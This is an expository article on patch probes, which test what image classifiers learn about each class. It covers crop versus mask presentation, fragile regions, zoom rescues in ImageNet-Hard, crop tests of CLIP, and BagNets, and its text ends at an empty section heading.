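# Image patches of different sizes as tests of what vision models have learned about each class

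## What a patch probe is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled photographs, and they are usually tested on ImageNet, whose standard version holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each label applies to the whole picture and doesn't show which part matters, so a network can reach high accuracy using evidence that nobody intended it to use.

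*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) describes a ResNet-50, a widely used network design from about 2016, that learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs where the waterbirds mostly appeared by water and the landbirds on land. Its accuracy was 98% on ordinary test pictures but fell to 41%, worse than guessing, when the backgrounds were swapped.

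A patch probe is one way to test what a trained classifier has learned. An experimenter shows the classifier one connected part of an image, usually a square, without the rest, records the output, and repeats with patches of other sizes and from other places. If the classifier labels a square of fur "beagle", it doesn't need the dog's outline to give that label. If it labels squares of open water "waterbird", something went wrong in training. How well the results support such conclusions depends on details that are easy to overlook, starting with what the output numbers mean.

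### Class evidence and probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, the logit, or class evidence. A formula called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{z_k}$ gives the second form, which contains only differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit therefore leaves the probability unchanged. As Setpal and Liu point out, the logit of a single class does not by itself determine the prediction.

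In a hypothetical network with only three classes, a picture gets logits of 6 for beagle, 5 for English foxhound and 1 for teapot, which makes beagle 72.7% probable. A floppy ear then comes into view and adds 2 to both dog logits. The beagle logit rises from 6 to 8, but the beagle probability rises only from 72.7% to 73.1%, because the ear is evidence for both breeds and doesn't help tell them apart.

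A class-specific feature is a visual pattern that raises the score of one class more than the scores of others, so a high score alone does not show that a patch contains one. The comparison also needs to state which classes it uses, because the choice affects the result. In the example, the original beagle logit is 2 above the average of all three logits but only 1 above the foxhound logit. Compared with the average of a thousand ImageNet classes, almost anything dog-like will look specific to beagles.

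Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, extracted ten recurring patterns from a ResNet-50's internal responses for the beagle class and computed how much each contributed to the beagle logit minus the foxhound logit. Several important patterns raised both logits, so their effects on the difference partly cancelled. One of the ten patterns favoured the foxhound. The same patterns separated the beagle more cleanly from the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often.

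### How much of the image a unit can respond to

The receptive field of a unit (one of the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output) is the part of the input that can affect it. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, each unit takes its input from a small window of the layer below, so the region grows from layer to layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived its width for a simple chain of $L$ layers:

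$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the step from one window to the next. Three layers with 3-pixel windows and a stride of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2 instead, the sum becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels.

In deep networks, the theoretical receptive field soon becomes larger than the image. The code library that accompanies the article, *receptive field* (2019), lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the usual 224-pixel input. Pixels outside this field cannot affect a unit, and those inside it do not affect it equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that central pixels reach a unit by many more paths than outer ones. Under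 simplifying assumptions, the width of the region with substantial influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical field grows linearly.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced vision transformers, which cut the input image into squares called tokens. An operation called self-attention can pass information between any two tokens from the first layer on, so no layer is limited to a small receptive field.

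### Three ways to present a patch

One can cut the patch out and enlarge it to fill the network's input. This adds no artificial colour, and searches for the smallest crop that people still recognize also start from crops. But the method magnifies and blurs the patch, removes information about where it was in the picture, and turns its edges into the edges of the image.

Experimenters can also keep the patch at its original size and position and replace all other pixels with a baseline value. The network then receives a large flat area with a hard border, which no training photograph contained. Experimenters reduce this problem in various ways. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) filled the hidden part with either zeros or a strongly blurred copy of the image, and slightly rounded the visible regions because sharp corners might themselves act as features.

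The remaining option is to restrict the network instead of altering the image. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets, networks whose receptive fields are at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. This method doesn't require enlarging patches or choosing a baseline value. However, the results describe networks trained under that restriction, and separate evidence is needed to show how far they apply to ordinary networks.

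*Out of the Black Box* (2018), by Ouarti and Carmona, shows how much it matters whether a patch is enlarged or placed on a black canvas at its own size. They cut non-overlapping crops from pictures of 20 classes and kept the crop with the highest probability for each class. Enlarged, these patches scored between 5% and 99%. They then placed a 150-pixel patch of a cat, which a network had labelled with 99% probability, on a black 600-pixel canvas at its own size. Its probability ranged from 60% down to 0.015%, depending only on its position. With 56-pixel patches on a 224-pixel canvas, ResNet-152, the strongest of their ImageNet networks, gave an average probability of only about 1% even at the best of 16 positions. These networks date from before 2018, and newer ones may well tolerate black surroundings better. Still, a patch's score is meaningful only for a given way of presenting it.

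### Pixels, shares and tokens

A vision transformer divides an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square tokens of side $P$. A 224-pixel square input with 16-pixel tokens therefore yields 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Enlarging a 56-pixel crop to 224 pixels magnifies it four times in each direction, so each token covers a region only 4 pixels wide in the original image. A dog's eye 12 pixels across, which could fit inside one token before enlargement, becomes 48 pixels across, or three tokens wide.

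If the same patch stays in place instead, it is 3.5 tokens wide. It touches between 16 and 25 tokens, some of them only in part, and the baseline value fills everything else. The network receives the same visible content in both cases, but here it occupies at most 25 tokens instead of being spread over 196.

Enlarging the crop adds no detail, because the resizing program fills 50,176 pixels by interpolating between the original 3,136. If the original photograph is 896 pixels wide, an experimenter can instead cut a 224-pixel square from it, which covers the same quarter of the width with sixteen times as many real pixels. The dog's eye is the same size in both crops, but it is blurred in the enlarged one and sharp in the other. A report that mentions only "25% crops" doesn't specify which kind the network received.

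Pixel width is also a poor unit for comparing networks, since they take inputs of different sizes. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 networks in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, and for that reason gave the visible region as a fraction of the image's area. This is easy to confuse with a fraction of its width. The 56-pixel patch spans 25% of the image's width but covers 6.25% of its area, and a square covering 20% of the area spans about 45% of the width.

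Neither share measures how much of the object is in view. A bird 56 pixels wide may fit entirely within the patch, with its outline and the arrangement of its parts visible. If the bird is 200 pixels wide, the patch spans 28% of its width and may show only part of a wing. Both are "small patches", but only the second tests whether the network can label a bird from a local detail. For questions about features, the share of the object is usually the most informative measure, but it takes the most work because somebody has to mark where the object is.

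Tokens are easily confused with probe patches because Dosovitskiy and colleagues also call the squares that become tokens "patches". Token size is part of the network's design, and the token grid covers every image the network processes. The experimenter chooses the size and place of a probe patch and may change them between trials. In normal operation, the network also adds a position code to each token and then mixes it with all the others, so a network with 16-pixel tokens does not necessarily classify from 16-pixel patches.

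### Sufficient, necessary, used

Suppose a patch shown alone brings the right label. Three different claims tend to run together at this point. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define two of them exactly. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the network gives image $x$, $x_S$ for the image with only region $S$ visible, and $x_{-S}$ for the image with only $S$ hidden. Then

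$$S \text{ is sufficient if } f(x_S) = f(x), \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } f(x_{-S}) \neq f(x).$$

They also require that no smaller part of $S$ pass the same test. A ResNet-50 labeled one of their pictures "colobus", a kind of monkey. Hiding a region around the muzzle changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey, so the region was necessary for distinguishing between the two.

Both definitions depend on the baseline value. Even a wholly hidden image gets some label, and if that label is the class in question, the empty region already counts as sufficient. Both definitions also leave out the model's confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a full picture of a washbasin got its label with a probability of 0.6, while the sufficient region got the same label with a probability of 0.04. Shitole and colleagues require the region to reach at least 90% of the full image's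 probability, so what counts as sufficient depends on the rule used.

A patch can be sufficient for a label without being necessary. For example, a network might label a picture "fox" when the fox logit exceeds 2, the fixed score of the nearest rival. If the face and the tail each add 4 to the fox logit and the rest of the picture adds nothing, either patch alone is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because the label changes only when both are hidden. If each patch added 1.5 instead, the whole picture would score 3 but either patch alone would fall short, so each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

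The redundant case occurs in practice. Shitole and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which three different regions, each shown alone, led the same network to the right label with high confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search through 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each divided into 49 cells. About 30% of the pictures had more than one region that met the 90% rule when two regions were allowed to share one cell.

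The third claim is that the network used the patch when it had the whole image, and neither the sufficiency test nor the necessity test settles whether it did. In the fox network above, the face did contribute, since hiding it lowers the logit from 8 to 4, even though the label stays the same. A second network might keep only the higher of the face and tail scores, and a third might take its score from the tail and use the face only when the tail is missing. Both would have a fox logit of 4 whether the face is visible or hidden. All three networks get the same results on both tests, yet the face played no part in the third network's label for the whole image. Changing the face to one worth 5 points while the tail stays in view would separate the second network from the third, because only the second network's logit would rise.

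Real networks are less orderly than these. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled a ladybug from both the full photograph and a small set of its pixels. When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph to that set, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. We therefore can't assume that a patch shown alone has the same effect as it does among its neighbours. Kelly and colleagues accordingly do not claim that the sufficient pixels they report were the only information behind a label.

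## How class scores change when the input is cropped

The most direct patch probe measures how the score for the correct class depends on the position and size of a crop. The experimenter places a square window of side length $S$ over the top left corner of the image, enlarges the crop to the network's input size, and records the network's score for the correct class. The window then moves by one pixel, or by more to save time, and the process repeats until the window has covered the whole image. Plotting each score at the centre of its window gives a map for that size. Summarizing the maps for several sizes in one number each, and plotting those numbers against $S$, gives a curve.

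That number can be the mean over all windows or the highest score that any window reaches:

$$m(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_c(x_i), \qquad b(S) = \max_{i}\, p_c(x_i)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the enlarged crops of side $S$, and $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class. If an object fills a quarter of the picture, most small windows miss it, so the mean is low at small sizes even when the network could recognize the object from any part of it. The maximum avoids this problem but favours small sizes because more small windows fit into a picture, which makes a high score by luck more likely. A photograph of 500 × 375 pixels has 128,226 positions for a window 75 pixels wide (20% of the shorter side) and only 15,276 for a window 300 pixels wide.

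In 2018, Ouarti and Carmona used a coarse version of this procedure to search for the best-scoring patch of each class. They ran it on eight networks, five for ImageNet classes and three for the 20 classes of a smaller dataset, Pascal VOC. The ImageNet networks received windows 37, 56, 75 and 112 pixels wide from four 224-pixel greyscale pictures per class. Larger patches had higher average probabilities, although some small ones also scored high. The averages rose with size even though picking the best square should have favoured the small size, because four pictures yield 144 non-overlapping squares 37 pixels wide but only 16 that are 112 pixels wide.

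Their test of a cat patch on a black canvas used only one patch, in many positions, so their averages over 20 patches per network show the effect of enlargement more reliably. Even at the best of 16 positions on black, the average class scores stayed near 1% or below in every ImageNet network, although the networks labelled patches of this size correctly after enlargement. Position mattered most in the strongest network, ResNet-152, where scores at the best position were about 2,260 times those at the worst, compared with about 20 times in the weakest, VGG-F. A size curve made from unenlarged patches would therefore largely have measured how well these networks classified patches surrounded by black.

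### Fragile regions

Neighbouring windows in a crop-score map overlap almost completely, so one would expect similar scores. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, checked this on 500 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, drawn from ten broad groups such as dogs, boats and furniture. They tested VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, three network designs from 2014 to 2016. Their maps record only whether the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes, a common test called top-5 correctness. They classified every possible square of each chosen size, which took eight graphics processors about five minutes per picture.

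A region is called fragile if a tiny change to it turns the network's right answer wrong or its wrong answer right. The change is either a shift, which moves the region by one pixel, or a shrink, which takes two pixels off its side length and keeps it within its old borders. The region is loosely fragile if at least one such change flips the answer, and strictly fragile if every one does. This gives four kinds of fragility: loose shift, loose shrink, strict shift and strict shrink. For example, a 75-pixel region contains nine different 73-pixel regions. If the network gets the original right, one wrong answer among the nine is enough for a loose shrink case, while a strict shrink case requires all nine to be wrong.

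ResNet was the most affected of the three networks. When the window spanned 20% of the shorter side of the image, almost 8% of regions were loosely fragile to shrinking. When it spanned 80%, almost 2% were. Srivastava and colleagues describe the difference as eightfold, but the fractions they give differ by a factor of four. Strict shrink cases, the closest counterpart to the minimal crops that psychologists have found for people, were rarer, at about 0.4% of regions at the 20% size. Part of the decline with size is geometric, since two pixels are 2.7% of the side of a 75-pixel window and 0.7% of the side of a 300-pixel one.

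A flip in top-5 correctness may only mean that the correct class slipped from fifth place to sixth. But Srivastava and colleagues also found sharp drops in the probability of the correct class between windows one or two pixels apart. In 40 sampled pairs of a fragile region and its slightly smaller version, the network's confidence differed by 56% on average, while people's success rates differed by 14.5%.

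Enlargement could explain the changes in class scores, because a slightly smaller crop is magnified slightly more, which moves everything in it. To check this, the researchers gave VGG-16 regions exactly 224 pixels wide, the model's input size, without resizing them. The results were the same. This control is most informative about shifts, since a region shrunk to 222 pixels would need resizing again.

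They then tested whether training could remove the problem, using a small network and CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Adding crops to the training pictures made fragile regions less common. Standard measures against overfitting also helped, especially dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The largest reduction was more than 12%, for crops 12 pixels wide, but many fragile regions remained at every crop size.

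Other researchers had already found networks sensitive to tiny movements. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tried several ways of changing an image by one pixel, and some of them changed the network's output in nearly 30% of cases. A known remedy is pooling, in which a layer keeps only the strongest response of each feature within some area. If that area is the whole image, moving an object should make no difference, because the strongest response stays the same wherever it occurs.

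Srivastava and colleagues used pooling to test whether fragile regions were just another case of this sensitivity to small shifts. They placed 12-pixel pictures on a black background and moved them by one pixel. These moves changed the label 75% of the time with small pooling areas, but only 10% of the time with the largest. They then applied the same networks to crops and moved the window instead of the object. Here the largest pooling area reduced fragile regions by only about 10%, and about 65% of the 12-pixel regions remained fragile. (These shares are much higher than those for ImageNet partly because any change of label counted, even from one wrong label to another.) Moving a window removes a strip at one edge and adds a new one at the opposite edge, and pooling cannot compensate for that. They reached the same conclusion when they filled the surroundings with black instead of enlarging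 the crops.

Much larger networks reduce this fragility only partly. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut 224-pixel crops from 256-pixel versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chosen so that the object stayed in view in every crop. For about 14% of the photographs, at least one single-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label. The same was true of about 7% for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures, and about 15% for open-CLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned pictures. These figures are shares of photographs and use only the top label, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier shares of regions. Even so, they show that one crop's score is an unreliable guide to the scores of nearby crops, so comparisons between two crop sizes are more reliable when they average over several nearby positions.

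### Crops that rescue a wrong label

In the maps of Srivastava and colleagues, a slight shrink corrected wrong answers about as often as it made right answers wrong. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studied such corrections over a much wider range of sizes.

Taesiri and colleagues resized each photograph so that its shorter side had one of 36 lengths between 10 and 1,024 pixels, then cut a 224-pixel crop around each of nine grid points, which gave 324 versions of each photograph. At a length of 256, the usual setting for ImageNet, a crop spans 87.5% of the shorter side. At 1,024 it spans about 22%. At lengths below 224, the picture appears small and black fills the rest of the crop. They counted a photograph as solvable if the network labeled at least one of its 324 versions correctly. They also used an algorithm to find the 36 most useful versions for each network and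 dataset.

| Network | Standard crop | Best of 36 versions | Best of 324 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.16% | 85.19% | 90.03% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 94.46% | 96.78% |
| ViT-B/32 (vision transformer) | 75.75% | 95.05% | 97.19% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 94.19% | 96.78% |
| Random guessing | – | 3.6% | 32.4% |

AlexNet correctly classified 90% of ImageNet photographs when given a well-chosen crop of each. Taesiri and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that later networks improved largely by finding the right region of a picture, and less by representing that region better.

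The figures give weaker support than they seem to. Identifying which of the 324 versions succeeded requires knowing the correct label. The random baseline is also too low for a fair comparison, because it assumes guesses are spread evenly over 1,000 classes. A network shown various parts of a terrier will mostly output dog breeds, and with 324 attempts it has a good chance of hitting the right one. The column for 36 versions leaves less room for luck, but the algorithm that chose those versions used the correct labels of the same photographs.

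Taesiri and colleagues also tested zooming without using labels to choose the crop. They modified MEMO, a method that adjusts a network to each test image until its predictions for 16 altered versions agree with confidence. Using random zoom-ins as the alterations raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 77.50%, a gain of 1.37 points. Judging by the table, knowing the right crop would add about 21 points.

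Zooming in helped with far more pictures than zooming out. With ResNet-50, 7.59% of ImageNet photographs were solvable only by zooming in and 0.40% only by zooming out. The comparison is uneven because 26 of the 36 lengths zoom in and 9 zoom out. Zooming out mattered more for sketches, of which 2.23% were solvable only that way. In one of the paper's examples, the standard crop cuts off part of a drawn animal, and zooming out shows the whole body.

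Such rescues show that more context does not always help. Both the fragile regions and the zoom study contain many cases where enlarging a crop turns a right answer wrong. The size curve can still rise, because it shows only that gains outnumber losses on average. A larger crop can cause an error even when it adds real evidence for the correct class. Suppose a two-class network sees a tight crop of a junco, a small bird, and gives junco a logit of 5 and park bench a logit of 2. A larger crop shows more of the bird and also the bench it sits on, and the logits become 6 and 7. The junco logit has risen, but the bench logit has risen more, so the probability of junco falls from 95% to 27%.

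In the zoom study, however, the improvement could have come from removing distracting surroundings or from showing the object in finer detail. Taesiri and colleagues name both benefits. A zoomed crop can show finer detail because it can keep more of the original pixels, whereas the standard procedure first reduces a photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side. An experimenter could separate the two effects by cutting the same region from the reduced picture and from the original and comparing the scores.

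Taesiri and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark ImageNet-Hard from pictures in several datasets that CLIP ViT-L/14 never labelled correctly in 324 attempts per picture. After they cleaned up the labels, 10,980 pictures remained. The best network they tested, EfficientNet-L2 with an 800-pixel input, reached 39% accuracy on the benchmark, against 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet. They estimate that 14.7% of the benchmark's labels are faulty.

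### Crop tests of CLIP and self-supervised models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It learned from 400 million pictures with captions to turn a picture $x$ and a text $y$ into vectors, $f(x)$ and $g(y)$, that point in similar directions when the two belong together. To classify, one compares the picture with a text such as "a photo of a beagle" for each candidate class and takes the class with the highest similarity:

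$$\text{sim}(x, y) = \cos\big(f(x), g(y)\big)$$

A crop map can use the similarity between the crop and a text in place of the logit, so the result depends on the text's wording as well as the crop. *Using Visual Cropping to Enhance Fine-Detail Question Answering of BLIP-Family Models* (2023) describes a map in which each small square combines the similarities of all the windows that cover it. This smooths the map, so a bright square might not score high on its own.

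Crop size affects CLIP and ImageNet-trained networks differently. Taesiri and colleagues varied the zoom on the centre of pictures from two datasets in which the object is usually in the middle. Zooming in made the ImageNet-trained networks more accurate, but zooming either in or out from the standard scale made CLIP less accurate. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP may already concentrate on the object, so that the crop removes nothing harmful, or that it may need some background to recognize the object at all.

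A measurement of CLIP's image vectors fits the second explanation better. *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification* (2025) reports that the vectors for tight crops of one class lie closer together than those for crops with more context, but their average lies further from the average for uncropped images. The tighter clustering should make classification easier, but the shift in the average makes it harder and could outweigh the benefit if class texts match whole photographs best.

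In *From Local Details to Global Context*, Cai, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of directing CLIP to a region of an image. They averaged across 60 regions per image, with sides 50% to 90% as long as the image's, and matched them with detailed class descriptions. Enlarged crops gave 70.98% accuracy on ImageNet, while setting everything outside the region to zero gave only 53.65%, although the regions and their content were comparable. The contrast that Ouarti and Carmona saw in 2018 therefore persists in milder form in a vision transformer trained on far more data. Cai and colleagues suspect that CLIP works better with crops because it was trained on them.

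The choice of region also mattered. On a dataset of bird species, the full method reached 53.58% with random crops and 61.01% with crops centred where the attention map of DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, was strongest. *$A^2$* (2026) also uses attention from a self-supervised network to pick a single crop for CLIP to classify. It reports that region selectors trained for the task often overfit to misleading backgrounds and do worse than this general attention. A patch probe that chooses crops from the classifier's own heat map could therefore carry over the bias it is meant to detect.

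In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, CLIP matched a crop around a bear's eyes with "monkey". When they ran the whole picture through the network up to the last layer and cut out the same area there, CLIP matched it with "bear". By that stage, attention has mixed information from the whole picture into every token, so the second test does not show what the eyes alone contribute.

In *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that CLIP responds poorly to local features. Their main evidence comes from changing the text while leaving the image whole. CLIP's average accuracy was 78.24% with class names and 24.31% with only descriptions of parts, such as "a red beak and striped wings". Replacing the class name with a wrong one lowered the similarity between the image and the text by 5.91 points on average, while replacing the description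 with one from another class lowered it by 0.23.

These differences are large, but they don't show how much of the error comes from the way CLIP processes images. Many classes share a fluffy tail or a striped wing, so a system that detected every part perfectly would still lose accuracy without the class names. The fault may also lie in how CLIP turns descriptions into vectors. Xue and colleagues tested whether averaging over nine random crops, each 10% to 75% of the original scale, improved results with detailed descriptions. Accuracy rose from 17.16% to 18.86% for aircraft models and from 60.02% to 61.17% for ImageNet, and stayed at 61.99% for human actions. Gains this small are weak evidence that crops reveal details CLIP otherwise misses, and averaging over several views could by itself produce some of the improvement. The study did not measure how accuracy changes with crop size.

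An experiment by Shifman and Weiss suggests the opposite. To make labels more stable, they cut a 140-pixel crop, covering 39% of the area, from each 224-pixel picture. A fixed random filter determined the crop's position, which made it practically arbitrary.

| Network | Whole 224-pixel picture | Arbitrary 140-pixel crop |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T (ImageNet-trained) | 78.29% | 73.31% |
| ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet-trained) | 83.47% | 78.10% |
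| open-CLIP | 69.33% | 67.77% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 82.66% |

The two ImageNet-trained networks lost about 5 points, and open-CLIP and DINOv2 lost about 1.5. DINOv2's accuracy rose with crop size, and crops from the centre did only slightly better than random ones. A crop of 140 pixels is large, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a crop contains only an eye or ear. But the results don't suggest that CLIP's image vectors depend unusually strongly on the whole scene.

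Shifman and Weiss classified open-CLIP's picture vectors without text, by comparing them with those of labelled pictures. Taesiri and colleagues and Xue and colleagues matched pictures with text, so the weakness they found may lie in that match. Training can strengthen it. According to *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026), plain CLIP labelled 41.4% of marked image regions correctly. Further training on whole pictures raised this only to 42.9%, while one version that also matched regions with phrases raised it to 54.3%. That training could also have changed the picture vectors themselves. Scoring the same small crops once against texts and once against labelled pictures, at several sizes, would show whether CLIP is limited by its picture vectors or by their match with text.

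## Models restricted to small patches

A low score for a small crop can mean that the crop contains little evidence for the class, or that a network trained on larger views handles small crops badly. Researchers can largely rule out the second explanation by training a network that processes each small patch separately and combines the results only at the last step. This network's accuracy gives a lower bound on how much class information the patches contain, since a better network might extract more.

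### How a BagNet reaches a label

BagNets revive the bag-of-features method, which many successful classifiers used before deep learning. These classifiers matched small pieces of a picture to a fixed vocabulary of "visual words", counted how often each word occurred, and chose a label from the counts, ignoring where the pieces were. According to Brendel and Bethge, they reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

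A BagNet also ignores position but learns its features from the photographs. Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50, whose 3×3 convolutions combine each point with its neighbours, and replaced most of them with 1×1 convolutions, which process each point separately. Because 1×1 convolutions do not enlarge the receptive field, it stops growing at 9, 17 or 33 pixels.

The network then describes each patch $x_i$ by a list of 2,048 numbers, $h(x_i)$. A linear classifier with weights $w_k$ and $b_k$ turns this list into a logit for each class $k$, and the network averages the logits over all $n$ overlapping patches:

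$$z_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w_k \cdot h(x_i) + b_k\big)$$

A softmax turns these averages into probabilities. Each patch adds its logit divided by $n$ to the average, whatever the rest of the picture contains. Training compares only the final output with the picture's label, so individual patches don't need labels.

BagNets reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. These patches cover 0.6% and 2.2% of the area of a 224-pixel input. BagNets are slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they keep a higher resolution through their layers.

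A model can reach these accuracies by combining hundreds of 17-pixel patches that each slightly favour the right class, even if none of them would be enough to identify the picture alone. An experiment on BagNet-33 suggests that the number of patches favouring a class matters a good deal. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch logit with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, which left only a count of patches for each class. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original.

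### The strongest patches of each class

Since every patch has its own logits, one can search a whole dataset for the patches that score highest for a class. Brendel and Bethge searched ImageNet's validation images and, for each class, collected the highest-scoring patches from images of that class and, separately, from images of all other classes.

For the tench, a large fish, many of the top patches showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people often pose for photos holding the fish up like a trophy. Text on the cover was the main evidence for "book jacket", and text on T-shirts and websites also scored highly for that class. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for handheld computers. Beaks were evidence for flamingos, but storks' beaks also scored highly for that class. The main evidence for "groom" was the place where a suit meets the neck.

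The stork patches show that the feature the network learned is less specific than the look of a flamingo's beak, though the flamingo patches alone might suggest that it had learned exactly that.

The same method can explain individual mistakes. BagNet-33 labelled a picture of a cleaver "granny smith", and the patches with the most evidence for the apple showed the edges of green cucumber pieces. Prominent lettering in a picture of a miniskirt led to the label "book jacket". VGG-16 also misclassified both pictures, but the same patches may not have caused its errors.

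### Testing whether evidence adds up

Averaging has a consequence that researchers can test in any network. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit of one class for image $x$, and let each $\delta_i$ be a change to one small area, such as painting it grey. If the changed areas lie more than one patch width apart, no patch contains two of them, and a BagNet satisfies

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

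The left side is how much the logit falls when all the areas change together, and the right side is the sum of how much it falls when each area changes alone.

Suppose a simple BagNet divides a picture of a bicycle into four separate patches with bicycle logits of 6, 2, 0 and 0, which average 2. The first two patches each show a wheel, and hiding a patch by painting it grey sets its logit to 0. Hiding the first wheel lowers the average by 1.5, hiding the second lowers it by 0.5, and hiding both lowers it by 2, which is the sum of the two individual drops.

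A network might give the picture a logit of 2 if both wheels are visible, and 0 otherwise. Hiding either wheel then lowers the logit by 2, so the separate falls add up to 4, but hiding both also lowers it by only 2. If another network gives a logit of 2 when at least one wheel is visible, the separate falls are both 0 and the joint fall is 2. Neither network satisfies the equation, because the effect of hiding one wheel depends on whether the other is visible. A BagNet has no such dependence, and Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

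To test ordinary networks, researchers divided pictures into a grid and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which hid about a quarter of each picture. They then replaced each of those squares separately and measured how well the sum of the separate effects on the network's output correlated with the effect of replacing them all together. In VGG-16, parts of the picture more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

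The correlation can be high even when the equation fails. If the joint fall were always half the sum of the separate falls, the correlation would be 1, but the equation would be wrong for every picture in which the logit changed. The VGG-16 result therefore allows for some regular redundancy between distant parts.

### Do ordinary networks use patches in the same way?

Brendel and Bethge conclude that many networks trained on ImageNet at least partly follow a bag-of-features strategy. BagNets' accuracy alone cannot establish this, so the argument depends on comparisons between BagNets and ordinary networks.

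The logits of BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 correlated with those of VGG-16 at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88. Brendel and Bethge treat these figures only as a first hint of similarity. Their caution is justified because two accurate classifiers will both give high logits to the right class and similar classes, even if one uses fur and the other uses outlines. Comparing VGG-16 with another whole-image network would help to show how much of the 0.88 correlation comes from accuracy alone.

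VGG-16 was also tested on texturised pictures. These are made by an algorithm that keeps the statistics of the original picture's network features but scrambles the arrangement of its parts. Many objects become hard for people to recognize, yet VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, so the network does not need the overall arrangement for most pictures. But the algorithm preserves feature statistics that a VGG network computes, so the test favours VGG-16 over people. The algorithm also doesn't work for ResNet and DenseNet, so these deeper networks could not be tested this way.

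In the most direct comparison, Brendel and Bethge used BagNet heat maps to decide which parts of a picture to hide from other networks. They masked the 100 squares, each 8 pixels wide, that a heat map ranked highest, and recorded the remaining probability of the network's leading class. They also ranked squares with four standard methods that compute importance from the tested network's own internals, of which DeepLIFT did best. A lower number in the table means that the masked squares mattered more to the network.

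| Tested network | After masking by DeepLIFT | After masking by BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

BagNet-17 found the important squares better than DeepLIFT did in all four networks, although its heat maps used no information about those networks. This is good evidence that the networks depend on the same places as BagNet-17, but weaker evidence that they use those places in the same way. A network that recognizes a dog by the arrangement of its eyes and nose would also lose confidence if the eyes disappeared.

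The table also shows that, with the same squares hidden, ResNet-152 kept an average probability of 0.371 and VGG-16 only 0.151. Brendel and Bethge take this as a sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships, which fits the stronger interactions those networks showed in the additivity test. The difference could also arise simply because ResNet-152 tolerates masks better.

BagNets therefore give fairly strong evidence about how VGG-16, a design from 2014, classifies images, and weaker evidence about the deeper networks. The experiments didn't include vision transformers, whose first layers can combine distant parts of a picture, so the VGG-16 result gives little reason to expect them to work like VGG-16.

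### When averaging hides a rare feature

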